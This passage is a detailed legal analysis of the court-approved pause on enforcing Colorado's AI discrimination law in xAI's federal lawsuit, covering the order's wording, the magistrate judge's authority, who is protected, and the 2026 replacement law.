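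The order's wording favors the literal reading. In paragraph 1, "on or before" describes the violations, not when Weiser may act. If the parties had only wanted him to wait, they could have written, more briefly and clearly, that he would not begin enforcement *until* 14 days after the ruling. Their wording sets no date on which he may start pursuing the earlier violations.

The literal reading also fits what xAI needed from the deal, which was protection from later penalties for what it did during the pause. If the deal had only delayed enforcement, xAI would have had to comply with the law anyway or risk penalties if it lost its case.

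The better reading of the order is that violations up to the cutoff date stay protected after the court rules, even if xAI loses. The word "temporarily" can fit this reading. Enforcement of the law as a whole stops only for a time, because the attorney general can pursue any violation that occurs after the cutoff date. A motion's title is also weak evidence of what an order means when the order's own text is fairly clear.

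This is less secure than it sounds, because a judge can usually revise an order like this one while the case continues. The attorney general could ask the court to clarify paragraph 1, or to change it if circumstances changed. Orders made during a lawsuit also normally end with it. If Weiser or a successor won the case, he could argue that the ban had ended and that he was free to pursue old violations. xAI would reply that the state had promised not to pursue them and that companies had relied on the promise. The order does not address that situation, and no court has yet had to interpret the order.

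### What the order left open

Chung set no calendar date for the stay to end. Its length depends on when the attorney general adopts rules, when xAI files its motion, and when the court issues its ruling, and only xAI has a deadline.

Other judges have monitored agreed stays more closely. In August 2026, Judge Beryl Howell extended one in *AAP v. HHS*, a suit against the federal health department, until March 30, 2027, and told the parties to report on the dispute's status by April 30. *Order Granting Stay* (2026), from another federal case in which both sides wanted a pause, sets no end date but requires a joint report within 90 days. Chung did not ask for any reports. The only activity on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket between his order and mid-November is a lawyer's withdrawal in early October.

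The missing end date mattered most under the original law, because the attorney general could have delayed the rules indefinitely. The replacement law largely fixed this by requiring him to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026) objected to parts of them for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, so xAI's 28 days had not yet begun. Even after the rules were adopted, the court would have no deadline for its decision.

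It is also unclear what would happen if the attorney general adopted the rules and xAI never filed its motion. Read literally, paragraph 1 would then protect violations forever, because the cutoff date depends on a ruling on that motion. A court seems unlikely to accept this. xAI would be disobeying paragraph 2, and the attorney general could ask the judge to lift the stay or dismiss the company's claims. But he would have to go to court to end the protection, because Chung did not make it lapse automatically if xAI missed its deadline. Dismissing xAI's claims might not end the case either, since the United States has its own complaint.

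xAI could also try to file early. "Within 28 days after" adoption sets a last date for the motion and does not expressly set a first one. The company would have little to gain from this, because an earlier ruling would bring an earlier cutoff date, and a judge might well refuse to consider a challenge to a law before the rules that explained it were final.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 also differ in which replacement laws they cover. Paragraph 1 bars enforcement of a replacement law only if the legislature enacted it "during this legislative session," which ended on May 13, 2026. Paragraph 2 ties the deadline for xAI's motion to rules under any replacement law, whenever enacted. If the legislature had waited until 2027 to replace SB24-205, xAI would still have had to file within 28 days of the new rules, but paragraph 1 would not have protected it from enforcement of the new law in the meantime.

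The order gives less guidance on violations that continue over time. A developer might fail to give a customer the required documents in February and still not have provided them in April. In the example above, the attorney general could presumably pursue the failure from March 16 onward. He would probably want February records to understand it, and xAI could object that he was investigating a protected period.

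The order left some smaller procedural points for the court to settle. Paragraph 3 suspends all deadlines until the court resolves xAI's motion, which, read strictly, includes Weiser's deadline to respond to that motion. Nobody can have intended this, since the judge would want to hear from him before ruling. Chung also did not say how long Weiser would have to answer the two complaints once the case resumed, so a judge would need to set a new date.

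## Was the stay an injunction, and could a magistrate judge order it?

The first paragraph of Chung's order works like an injunction because it restricts what a state official can do, though nobody had asked for an injunction and Chung did not call the order one. Whether it counts as an injunction matters because a magistrate judge cannot decide a motion for one unless all the parties have agreed to let him handle the case, and here they had not. No court has ruled on whether Chung had the power to include that paragraph.

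### Was it a restraining order or a preliminary injunction?

Some accounts overstated what the court had ordered. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, wrongly calls the order a "temporary restraining order," though it correctly says that Chung granted it without weighing the constitutional arguments.

A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*) allows a judge to issue one without notifying the other side if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard. An order issued without notice expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period.

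xAI had not asked for a restraining order. Weiser was already in the case and had agreed to the pause, and the law was still two months from taking effect, so there was no emergency. The 14 days in Chung's order, which run from a future ruling, have nothing to do with the 14-day limit in Rule 65.

A preliminary injunction usually lasts longer, and Rule 65 adds requirements beyond weighing the merits and harms. The other side must have notice, and the plaintiff must give security, meaning money or a guarantee that would cover the other side's losses if the injunction proved mistaken. The security requirement applies to xAI but not to the United States. The judge must give reasons and describe the forbidden acts in the order, without referring to another document.

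Chung required no security and made no finding about irreparable harm or xAI's chances of winning. He also called xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction "forthcoming," which would make little sense if he had just granted one.

MLex's headline more accurately described the order as a judge's approval of an "agreement to pause enforcement." Squire Patton Boggs called it a "stay in enforcement," which is also fair because the parties used nearly the same words in the title of their motion.

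### Why it might count as an injunction anyway

Courts do not always classify an order by its name. The Supreme Court explained the difference between a stay and an injunction in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), reproduced by FindLaw. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to halt his deportation while an appeals court reviewed his case. A 1996 statute made it very hard for courts to "enjoin" a deportation, so he needed the justices to find that a stay was not an injunction.

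Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, said that an injunction tells someone what to do or not to do, whereas a stay acts on the legal proceeding, either by pausing part of it or by temporarily depriving an order of its force. He conceded that the two overlap, because both can stop an official from acting before a court has decided whether the action is legal. But a stay does this by "temporarily suspending the source of authority to act" and does not direct the official's conduct.

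By that test, Chung's order contains both a stay and an injunction. Paragraph 3, which suspended the deadlines in the lawsuit, is an ordinary stay. Paragraph 1 looks like an injunction, because Chung did not suspend the statute that gave Weiser authority to enforce SB24-205 but directed "the defendant" not to use that authority. Roberts also noted that an order relating only to the conduct or progress of litigation before the court is not ordinarily an injunction. That does little to make paragraph 1 an ordinary stay, because a state investigation of an AI company would take place outside the lawsuit.

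*Carson v. American Brands* (1981) suggests that an order can be an injunction even if the person it restrains has agreed to it. Black employees at a tobacco company's Richmond Leaf Department had settled a discrimination suit, and the parties asked the judge to enter the settlement as a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties have negotiated. The judge refused because he thought it was illegal to give relief to all present and future Black employees and not just to actual victims of discrimination.

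The employees appealed, and the appeals court dismissed the case because it did not consider the refusal an order "refusing" an injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The proposed decree would have permanently forbidden the company to discriminate and set hiring goals for some supervisory jobs. The Supreme Court said this forward-looking relief was at the core of the settlement, so rejecting the decree had the practical effect of refusing an injunction, even though the company had agreed to the terms.

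The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), a dispute over election districts in Texas. The trial court had said that its orders were not injunctions. The Supreme Court replied that the label "is not dispositive" and looked at what the orders did. Otherwise, it reasoned, trial judges could shield their orders from appeal by avoiding the word "injunction." It cited *Sampson v. Murray*, a 1974 case in which it had treated an order labeled a temporary restraining order as a preliminary injunction.

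*Carson* and *Abbott* concerned which orders a party can appeal right away, and *Nken* concerned the wording of a deportation statute. None of them involved the powers of a magistrate judge. But a court that applied their approach to paragraph 1 would have trouble distinguishing it from a temporary injunction that the parties had agreed on.

### How the motion reached Chung

Without the parties' consent, Chung's authority depended on what a district judge could refer to him under section 636 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. A district judge can refer almost any pretrial matter to a magistrate judge for decision, but the statute lists eight exceptions, and the first is "a motion for injunctive relief." The others include motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment (judgment without a trial). Congress added this list in *Public Law 94-577* (1976). On an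 excepted motion, the magistrate judge can only recommend a ruling. The parties then have 14 days to object, and the district judge decides the disputed points afresh.

Chung had given the parties until June 2 to return the consent form, but xAI filed it within a day, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The docket entry, "All parties do not consent," could mean that one side refused or that both did. The parties did not have to explain, because the statute lets them withhold consent without penalty.

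Domenico's general referral of the case followed the statute's division between motions that Chung could decide and motions on which he could only recommend a ruling. Domenico's later referrals of the two joint motions are brief docket entries that do not specify whether he wanted a decision or a recommendation. The United States had joined the case by then, and the docket shows no consent from it either.

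Chung treated the revised motion as one he could decide himself. He could instead have recommended that Domenico grant it, which would probably have delayed the parties by a couple of weeks at most, since nobody was likely to object. If Domenico had approved the pause, there would be no question about authority.

### Did Chung have the power to grant it?

The wording of section 636 gives Chung a reasonable argument. The exception is for "a motion for injunctive relief," and the parties had filed something with a different title, mainly to put the lawsuit on hold. xAI's actual motion for an injunction would come later, and Domenico would have to decide it.

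However, courts have not always treated the list in section 636 as complete. A legal practice guide, *2.12 Magistrate Judge Jurisdiction*, describes a case in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that a magistrate judge could not send a lawsuit back to state court, even though a motion to do so is not on the list. The court reasoned that the ruling determines whether a case can continue in federal court, just as a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction does. This decision does not bind courts in Colorado. But if they also went by a motion's effect, it would be harder to argue that a magistrate judge could grant the joint motion, since part of its effect was to stop a state from enforcing a law.

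The parties' agreement eases the practical concern about a magistrate judge issuing the order more than it resolves the legal one. Congress mostly reserved for district judges the rulings that can decide a case or seriously burden one side, and here no party lost a contested issue. But agreeing to an order's terms is different from agreeing that a magistrate judge may issue it. Courts sometimes infer consent to a magistrate judge from the parties' conduct, but xAI had filed a form 13 days earlier reporting a lack of consent. Domenico's referral cannot supply the missing authority either, because section 636 limits what a district judge may refer.

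Chung's other possible source of authority is the court's power to manage its own cases. In *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court described the power to pause a lawsuit as part of every court's inherent control over its docket. Like xAI, the companies in *Landis* had sued to stop the enforcement of a statute, though theirs was federal. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the government asked to pause their suits while it pursued a single test case on the statute's validity. The Court said that judges abuse this power if a stay goes beyond "the bounds of moderation."

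The Court relied on *Landis* again in *Clinton v. Jones* (1997), Paula Jones's lawsuit against President Bill Clinton. An appeals court had treated a stay as the "functional equivalent" of temporary immunity for the president. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court disagreed and saw the stay as an exercise of the trial judge's broad discretion over the docket. This gives Chung's defenders some support, because it shows that a stay's practical effects do not always turn it into something else.

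Both cases, however, were about pausing lawsuits. They easily justify paragraph 3, but a court's power to manage its docket does not obviously let it control a state's investigations.

Paragraph 1 is easier to defend as a condition of the pause. Chung found that a stay would not prejudice xAI, which would have been a strange finding if Weiser could have investigated the company while its lawsuit was paused. On this view, the ban on enforcement kept the pause fair to xAI, and a judge who can grant a stay should be able to attach such a condition.

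This argument works for xAI but is much weaker for other companies. They had no lawsuit on hold, so the delay created no disadvantage for the court to correct. If the original joint motion protected only xAI, as seems likely, Chung would have had a stronger basis for granting it. The ban also appears to permanently protect violations that occur by the cutoff date, which is hard to justify as a condition of a temporary pause.

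Chung clearly had the power to suspend the deadlines and set a date for xAI's motion. His power to forbid enforcement is doubtful, mainly because the ban covers much more than the lawsuit in front of him. Domenico could remove the doubt by issuing the same ban himself, but the parties have had little reason to ask him to.

### Could anyone object or appeal?

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 72. Magistrate Judges* gives a party 14 days after receiving a magistrate judge's decision on a pretrial matter to file an objection with the district judge. Assuming the parties received the order on the day Chung entered it, the deadline was May 11. The docket shows no objection. A party that misses the deadline cannot later challenge a defect in the order, and even a timely objection succeeds only if the order is "clearly erroneous" or contrary to law.

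This part of Rule 72 covers only matters that do not dispose of a claim or defense, so a party could try to avoid the deadline by arguing that an injunction needs the other procedure, in which the magistrate judge makes a recommendation and the district judge decides. That argument would be somewhat awkward for any of the three parties, because they had all asked for the order. A consumer group that opposed the pause could not have used Rule 72 unless the court had first let it join the case.

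An appeal would have been harder still. Parties normally have to wait until a case is over to appeal, but 28 U.S.C. § 1292(a)(1) lets them immediately appeal a district court's order granting or refusing an injunction, or refusing to lift one. Because the parties had not consented to Chung deciding the case, anyone who wanted to appeal under this exception would first have had to take the matter to Domenico.

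If the order was an injunction only in its practical effect, the appealing party would also have to meet two conditions the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Carson*. The order must threaten a "serious, perhaps irreparable, consequence," and an immediate appeal must be the only effective way to challenge it. The employees in *Carson* met these conditions partly because the company might have been entitled to back out of their settlement if the case had gone to trial first.

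Weiser could hardly have shown that the order caused serious harm in the spring of 2026, because he had requested it and the law was not yet in force. A later attorney general might have a better case, for example if Domenico refused a request to lift the ban so that the state could investigate a company. The state could probably appeal that refusal immediately if paragraph 1 is an injunction, but would probably have to wait if it is only a stay.

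The state would want to call the order an injunction, both so it could appeal and so it could argue that Chung had no authority to issue it. xAI would be better off insisting that it had received only a stay, even though it went to court to get an injunction.

### What if the state broke the order?

If the attorney general opened an investigation that the order forbids, xAI could ask the court to hold him in contempt, which can lead to fines or other penalties. Chung could have handled civil contempt himself if the parties had consented to Chung presiding over the case. Because they did not, section 636 requires him to certify the facts to a district judge. Chung could order the attorney general to appear and explain why he should not be held in contempt, but Domenico would hear the evidence and decide on any punishment.

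The attorney general could argue in his defense that Chung never had the authority to forbid enforcement. xAI would answer that the state had asked for the order, had not objected in time and had benefited from the delay. A judge would probably have little sympathy for the state, but that would not settle whether the order was valid. If the order was invalid, xAI could try to hold the state to the stipulation, but an agreement alone is harder to enforce against a state than a court order.

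Weiser's departure from office would not end the ban, because xAI sued him in his official capacity and a successor would replace him as the defendant. Other companies might also be able to enforce the order, because under Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an order that grants relief to someone outside the case is enforced by the same procedure as for a party.

The order would be of little use to a company challenging a similar law in another state. A federal trial court's decisions do not bind other judges, and this one contains no constitutional reasoning to persuade them. A company could cite it as an example of a state agreeing to wait, but not as a sign that laws like Colorado's are unconstitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the relief granted as "None yet" and names no prevailing party.

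### A similar agreement in California

The federal government had made a comparable deal a few months earlier, and a district judge signed it. In November 2025, the government sued California over SB 627 and SB 805, which restrict face coverings for law enforcement officers and require them to identify themselves. The parties agreed to hold off on enforcement against federal officers, and Judge Christina Snyder of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved their stipulation on December 9 in *United States v. State of California* (2025).

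As in Colorado, the judge found "good cause," suspended the state's deadline to answer the complaint and did not discuss whether the laws were constitutional. California's officials also kept their right to argue that they were the wrong people to sue. But Snyder was a district judge with the power to issue injunctions, so her authority did not depend on whether the order counted as one.

Snyder also worded the ban more gently than Chung. She wrote that the state's officials "agree" not to enforce the laws, whereas Chung wrote that Weiser "shall not" do so. Her wording makes it more obvious that the restriction came from the parties, but the difference is smaller than it looks because she included the agreement among the things she was ordering.

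California's promise was much easier to track. The federal government had already filed its motion for a preliminary injunction, and its last brief was due on January 5, 2026, so the judge could rule fairly soon. Chung's order set no such dates.

The California order also only delays enforcement, barring it "until such time as the Court rules" on the motion. Chung's order protects violations according to when they occurred and does not contain the word "until", though Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes it similarly, as prohibiting enforcement "until" 14 days after the ruling.

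## Whom did the stay protect, and from what?

Chung's order protected companies only from the state attorney general's enforcement of Colorado's AI law. It covered every company, although xAI was the only one that had sued. It did not change the law's start date or affect any other law against discrimination.

### Every company, or only xAI?

Most accounts treated the order as covering everyone. Bloomberg Government reported that the law "won't be enforced" until the court ruled on xAI's motion, and Fisher Phillips told employers that the order shielded them from investigation. The Gazette and Cooper and colleagues mentioned a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. Cooper and colleagues also warned other developers and deployers to follow the case to learn whether they would have to comply.

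The text favors the broad reading. Chung barred enforcement "for alleged violations of SB24-205" without specifying whose violations. He named xAI later in the same sentence, where he tied the cutoff date to the company's motion, so he could have named it in the ban too. If the original joint motion contained the narrower promise, as seems likely, he also had that wording available when he denied the motion as moot.

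A promise limited to xAI would have been of little use to the United States, because the federal complaint objected to the pressure on deployers and xAI says it is not a deployer. Weiser's statement of intention in the three-party motion, as StateScoop quotes it, was not limited to xAI.

The broad reading is probably right, because the order makes sense without adding the words "against xAI" to the ban. The best argument for the narrow reading is that courts normally give relief to the people who ask for it. xAI asked only for its own protection and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, did not seek a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many. A judge might therefore read the ban as if it included those words.

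### Could a court protect companies that had not sued?

If Weiser had fought the case and lost, xAI would have had trouble getting such wide protection because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). That case concerned President Trump's executive order ending birthright citizenship for some children born in the United States. Individuals, organizations and states had challenged the order in three lawsuits, and the trial judges had blocked it for everyone in the country.

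The justices voted 6–3 to narrow those injunctions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*, the Court held that "universal" injunctions probably exceed the authority Congress has given federal courts. A judge may order only what is necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue.

Outsiders to a lawsuit can still benefit by accident. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the example of a person who sues a neighbor over loud music. The judge can't quiet the music for that person alone, so an order to turn it down helps the whole street. A ban on enforcing an AI law is different, because a judge can easily limit it to one company. Colorado could have investigated a maker of résumé-screening software without affecting xAI.

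*CASA* involved a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning was about the powers of federal judges, so it should also apply when they block state laws. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a dissent, quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the government could keep enforcing an illegal policy against everyone who had not yet sued. In Colorado's case, each developer or employer that wanted protection would have needed its own lawsuit or a class action.

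The United States had a better claim to a broad order than xAI did. It could argue that SB24-205 was pushing companies across the economy to discriminate, and that blocking enforcement against only one of them would not give the government complete relief. *CASA* did not rule out such arguments. The states in that case said they needed a nationwide injunction because families move across state lines, and the Supreme Court left that argument to the lower courts.

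Weiser's agreement greatly reduces the problem. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent decree that gives broader relief than the judge could have ordered after a trial. The decree must still resolve a dispute the court has power to hear and stay within the general scope of the case. Chung's order was not a final decree, but the same reasoning applies fairly well. Weiser could have declined to enforce the law against anyone without involving a court, so he had the authority to agree not to enforce it.

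*CASA* could still matter if a later Colorado attorney general wanted to narrow the ban. The attorney general could argue that xAI does not need its competitors to be protected, and a judge could limit the order to xAI without reducing the company's own protection. The United States would then have to defend the wider coverage. That would be slightly awkward because the Justice Department had persuaded the Supreme Court, ten months before the Colorado deal, that judges should not protect people outside a case. The department could answer that Colorado had consented, whereas the Trump administration had been fighting the orders against it.

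### Could another company enforce the order?

If Weiser had broken the agreement and opened an investigation of a Denver bank, the bank could have cited Rule 71 but would still have had to show that it was entitled to enforce the order.

*Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) would have been a problem for the bank. In that case, the Supreme Court said that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties meant them to benefit. Some appeals courts have read that statement narrowly and let intended beneficiaries enforce a decree. The bank could have argued for the same reading, but its lawyers could not have been confident of winning.

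It would have had a stronger case using the order as a defense. It could have answered a demand for documents by pointing out that a federal judge had forbidden the investigation, and argued that penalizing it for relying on the order would be unfair. It could also have asked the Justice Department to complain to the court, and the department would probably have agreed, since Shumate had publicly said that the deal covered every AI company.

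Outsiders had no say in whether the protection lasted, which was the larger weakness. If the three parties had agreed to narrow the ban, or the plaintiffs had dropped their cases, the bank could have lost its protection without a hearing. xAI had no particular reason to bargain for its competitors. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave sensible advice in telling other companies to keep watching the case, even if they described the promise too narrowly.

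### In force but not enforced

A law is in force when people have a legal duty to obey it, even if no one will punish them for disobeying. Chung's order dealt only with punishment, but some advice to employers blurred the difference. Fisher Phillips wrote that what companies did before the cutoff date "will not be subject to the Colorado law." That conduct would have been subject to the law, but the attorney general could not have acted on it.

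The legislature wrote the start date into the duties themselves. The 2024 act required developers to use reasonable care "on and after February 1, 2026," and a 2025 amendment changed the date to June 30. A court order addressed to the attorney general could not change that date. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), a law firm's alert dated May 1, correctly stated that the law was still due to take effect on June 30, but did not mention that a judge had paused enforcement four days earlier.

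Law and the Workplace told employers that the law would not take effect on that date. This turned out to be right, but because of the legislature, not the stay. Both chambers had passed the replacement bill by then, and the governor was expected to sign it.

The distinction would have mattered if no replacement had passed. From June 30, developers would have owed deployers documentation about their systems, but a deployer that did not receive it could neither have sued under SB24-205 nor gotten the attorney general to act. It would have had to rely on its contract with the developer. Many business contracts also require each side to obey applicable laws, so a company that ignored SB24-205 might have breached a contract even while it was protected from state enforcement.

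### An employer in July 2026

A hypothetical example shows how much the order did not affect. In it, SB24-205 takes effect on June 30 without changes. In July, a Denver company with 200 workers uses a vendor's software to rank 300 applicants for office jobs. The software marks people down for long gaps in employment, which lowers women's scores more often than men's. The company has not done an impact assessment and does not tell applicants about the software.

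| Who might act | Over what | Could they act during the stay? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | The missing assessment and notices, under SB24-205 | No, because of the order |
| A district attorney | The same violations | No, because SB24-205 left enforcement to the attorney general |
| A rejected applicant | The same violations | No, because SB24-205 did not allow private suits |
| A rejected applicant | Sex discrimination, under federal or Colorado law | Yes |
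| A federal or state civil rights agency | Sex discrimination, under the laws it enforces | Yes |
| The attorney general | Any false advertising by the vendor, under general consumer protection law | Yes |

The order changed only the first row, since SB24-205 itself had already ruled out the second and third.

The applicant's strongest claim would probably be under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. She would first have to file a charge with a civil rights agency. If she then showed in court that the software's scoring had a disparate impact on women, even if no one intended it, the company would have to show that the scoring was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it did, she could still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the company had refused to use.

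Federal agencies had become less likely to bring a disparate-impact case on the applicant's behalf. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told them to review pending matters that relied on that theory. But she could still sue. As Mondaq's *Colorado AI Act Implementation Delayed* explains, the order did not amend any statute, so disparate-impact liability remained in Title VII and in federal housing and credit laws.

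Even if the company had followed every requirement of SB24-205, including the impact assessment, the law would not have protected it from her suit. According to the text in FindLaw's *Enforcement by attorney general* (2025), the law did not change any other claims or defenses. Its presumption of reasonable care and its defense for companies that fixed their own violations applied only when the attorney general sued.

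The stay could still have hurt the applicant indirectly. Without a notice, she might never learn that software had ranked her, and if she did sue, her lawyers would have no impact assessment to request.

### What law firms told their clients

After the 2025 special session, but before xAI sued, the large employment law firm Littler told Colorado employers to consider a "wait-and-see" approach because it expected legislators to cut the law back. The April order made waiting safer, but several firms told clients to use the time to find out what AI they were using.

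Fisher Phillips gave employers the most detailed recommendations. It advised them to inventory every AI tool involved in hiring, pay or performance reviews, and to learn what data each one used and how it affected decisions. It also advised asking vendors about known limitations and how a person should review the results. The firm recommended bias audits even if Colorado stopped requiring them (technically, SB24-205 required impact assessments), because discrimination was still illegal and more applicants were suing over AI hiring tools.

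Fennemore's *AI Law Update for Colorado Employers* (2026), written partly for construction companies, gave narrower advice. It suggested that employers inventory their tools, particularly vendors' hiring platforms, so they could respond quickly once they knew what the law would require. The attorney general's office had said it had not begun formal rulemaking, so employers could not yet know in detail what compliance would involve.

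Baker McKenzie called the stay a "short-term reprieve" and recommended building AI governance on frameworks such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This was fairly low-risk because a program based on that framework would have helped a deployer comply with SB24-205 as written, and a multinational company could use the same program elsewhere. An employment-law article on American Legal Blogger (2026) likewise warned employers not to neglect AI governance because of the pause.

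Squire Patton Boggs emphasized the relief more, seeing "breathing room" for companies that had been preparing impact assessments and disclosures. Because Weiser had not begun writing rules, the firm thought enforcement realistically would not begin until well after June 30, whatever happened in court.

These firms largely agreed on what to do. An inventory is cheap and useful under almost any AI law, whereas an impact assessment written to SB24-205's specifications could have become useless within weeks. In May 2026, it made sense to do the inventory and put off the assessment. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so their warnings against relaxing deserve some skepticism, but the risk of private discrimination suits was real, and the stay did not reduce it.

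Whether to run a bias audit was a harder choice. An audit could let an employer fix a problem before anyone sued, but if the employer ignored the problem, the audit could become evidence for an applicant's lawyers. A company therefore had reason to decide how it would respond to a bad result before ordering the audit.

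## What happened to the stay when Colorado replaced the law?

Colorado replaced SB24-205 seventeen days after Chung's order, and the order almost certainly covers the new law too. The new law should therefore take effect on January 1, 2027 without the attorney general being able to enforce it yet. How long he must wait depends partly on rules that he had apparently not finished by late November.

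### What the new law requires

The replacement bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and passed the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Polis signed it on May 14. It was the first bill he signed after the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

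The new law, also called the ADMT Act, regulates "automated decision-making technology." The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make or assist a decision about someone. The law covers the technology if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

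| Subject | SB24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management programs and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Included how they had tested for and reduced discrimination | Covers uses, training data, known limitations and instructions |
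| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Principal reasons, and how much the AI contributed | Plain description of the decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No general exemption |

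The new law also leaves out the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception that xAI had challenged. It relies mainly on older laws to address discrimination. If someone wins a case under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws over a decision that the technology influenced, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI contracts immediately, because the act voids clauses that make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory acts.

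The act covers mostly the same decisions as the 2024 law, but it no longer includes legal services. It also exempts many health-care organizations, except when they make employment decisions. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the act is broader in one way, because a decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a job, loan or other covered opportunity, whereas the 2024 law required a material legal or similarly significant effect.

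Companies also get a chance to fix violations. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, he must send a notice and wait 60 days before suing. The working group's March draft would have allowed 90. He can skip the waiting period if a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. Under SB24-205, a company had to find and fix the problem itself and then prove in its defense that it had done so.

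### Did the order cover a law signed after the session?

Chung's order bars enforcement of SB24-205 and of any law replacing or amending it that was "enacted during this legislative session." SB 26-189 is clearly a replacement, because it repeals and rewrites the part of Colorado's statutes that SB24-205 created. But Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution 26-026* (2026) set May 13 as the end date, and Axios' *3 themes that defined the 2026 legislative session in Colorado* (2026) confirms that lawmakers went home that day.

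If a bill is "enacted" only when the governor signs it, SB 26-189 was enacted a day after the session ended, so the order does not cover it.

This is a weak argument. The legislature had finished its work by May 12, the date Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives for final passage. The bill opens with "Be it enacted by the General Assembly," which is consistent with the idea that legislators do the enacting. The governor also had 30 days to act on the bills left on his desk, so a late bill could easily become law after the session, as SB24-205 did in 2024.

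The parties would have known all this when they agreed on the wording in late April. A condition that depended on how fast Polis signed the bill would have made little sense. They more likely wanted to cover whatever this legislature passed and exclude laws from later years.

Nobody has disputed this in court. As of November 16, the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed nothing new except the lawyer's withdrawal in October, so no party had asked the court to clarify or change the order. Neither plaintiff had amended its complaint, so both complaints were still about SB24-205.

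There is little outside commentary on the question. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement of the new act as "currently suspended." This supports the broad reading, but it is a passing remark in a trade publication, and in October there was nothing to enforce yet. Davis Polk's guide to the new law mentions xAI's suit but not the stay.

### Does the start date depend on the rules?

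The act's effective-date section sets January 1, 2027, and applies the act to consequential decisions made on or after that day. Davis Polk says the act takes effect then "provided" the attorney general completes the required rulemaking by that date, but the statute contains no such condition.

The confusion probably comes from a separate deadline. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1 on what companies must disclose after an unfavorable decision and on how consumers can correct their data or get human review. If he missed that deadline, he would violate the statute, but companies would still have to comply with the act from January 1, with less guidance.

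If the attorney general issued the rules late, the stay would last longer, because xAI's motion would come later and so would the cutoff date. He would then have to wait longer to enforce a law that was already in effect.

### Was the old law in force in the meantime?

In practice, Colorado replaced SB24-205 before it took effect, and the law is usually described that way, but the description may not be quite accurate legally.

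The new act repeals the old provisions and replaces them in a single section, most of which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act does not change the June 30, 2026 start date that legislators had set for the old duties. On a literal reading, SB24-205 came into force on June 30 and stays in force until the end of the year. An employer that used AI to rank applicants in September should, on that reading, have had a risk management program and an impact assessment.

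The attorney general's office also seems to have treated at least part of the old law as still valid. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, the office cites a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as one source of its power to write rules. It had a practical reason to do so. The new act's two orders to write rules took effect immediately, but its general rulemaking power seems to have been left off the list of provisions that did. (The list instead includes a neighboring paragraph about adding parties to lawsuits, which looks like a numbering mistake.)

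No court has considered the question, and a judge might be reluctant to conclude that legislators had let a law they were replacing take effect for six months. But if the literal reading is right, the stay blocked enforcement of a law that was in force, which is more than most accounts suggest it did.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer. The order matters more for later enforcement, because repealing a statute in Colorado does not normally cancel penalties that companies have already incurred under it. Without the order, a future attorney general could at least have tried to penalize companies for what they did in the second half of 2026.

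### Why the chatbot law is probably outside the stay

Legislators passed a second AI law that spring, HB 26-1263, which also starts on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), it covers companies that offer the public AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. They must:

- estimate users' ages
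- tell users that they are dealing with AI
- have a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm
- report each year to the attorney general

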